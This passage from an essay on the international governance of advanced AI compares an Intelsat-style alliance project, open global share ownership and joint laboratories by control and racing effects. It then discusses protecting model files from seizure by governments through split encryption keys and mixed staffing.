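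Washington is more likely to accept this than a laboratory with equal votes. The allies would get a say in decisions that American companies and officials now make without them. Under the voting rules of 1964, for example, Western European countries voting together could have blocked the project's release of a model they considered unsafe. They could not have forced a release, or prevented the United States from leaving and continuing alone.

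The United States needs partners less now than it did for satellite communications, because an American laboratory can train an AI model without anyone's permission, whereas a satellite call needs someone at the other end. Its allies can offer substantial resources, including money, customers and the machines that make advanced chips, but the United States already gets most of these through ordinary trade.

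The project might reduce racing within the alliance by merging companies that now compete, and a larger lead would give it more time for safety work. But China would see its main rival joining forces with the world's richest countries, and would have a reason to speed up. China did join Intelsat in 1977, once membership offered it more than staying out. An AI project would be more likely to bring China in if it published its safety rules and stated the terms for China's entry from the start.

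### Shares that anyone can buy

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes keeping AI development in private companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal controls. Their home government would set safety rules for them and reduce the risk of investors' property being seized. Governments could add international agreements where possible. Bostrom calls the model imperfect but thinks it more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if advanced AI arrives soon.

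It has the advantage of being practical, because companies already exist, investors understand shares, and the United States would not have to nationalise anything or give another government a veto. But control would stay with managers, large shareholders and the home government. A person in Malawi would have no vote without money to invest, and the country's annual output of roughly $12 billion would buy only about 1% of a company worth $1 trillion.

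Wide ownership would not slow development, and could speed it up by bringing in more money. But it could make a race less bitter, because a country that owned part of the winner would lose less by coming second. If Chinese investors held 10% of a company that paid out $1 trillion a year, they would receive $100 billion, over three times what China's people would get from the windfall payment in the earlier example. Dividends would not reassure a Chinese government that feared for its security, because they would not protect it against a superior army. American law also restricts foreign investment in sensitive technology, and Congress would be especially reluctant to relax it for China.

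| Design | Who would control the system | Would the leaders join? | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint developer for middle powers | Its member governments | No, it is meant for other countries | Adds a competitor, unless it replaces several |
| Joint laboratory under a convention | The parties, under voting rules still to be agreed | Perhaps, if neither is confident of winning | Slows it only if national projects stop |
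| Project modelled on Intelsat | Mainly the United States at first | The United States might, China probably not | Less racing among allies, perhaps more with China |
| Open global investment | Managers, large shareholders and the home government | The United States could easily, China with difficulty | Makes losing less costly but does not slow development |

### Control of the files and the chips

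Whatever the voting rules, a government could try to take over a model that runs on its territory. Spreading data centres among countries, as the consultants of 1946 proposed for uranium plants, would give only limited protection, because a country that seized one centre might get a complete copy of the model. It would still have only part of the computing power, so it could run fewer copies than the other members.

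Engineers could encrypt the model's files and divide the key among governments. If five governments each held a part and any four parts could unlock the files, no government could use a stolen copy alone, and any two could together block access. But the files must be readable inside the chips while the model runs, so the members would also have to trust the chips' designers, who are mostly American.

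A mixed staff would help too, because an American official could not easily order a secret change to the system if Japanese, German and Canadian engineers worked on every part of it. These engineers could also take what they learned home, which would benefit countries that want to build up their skills but would be a danger if one of those countries later left to start its own project.
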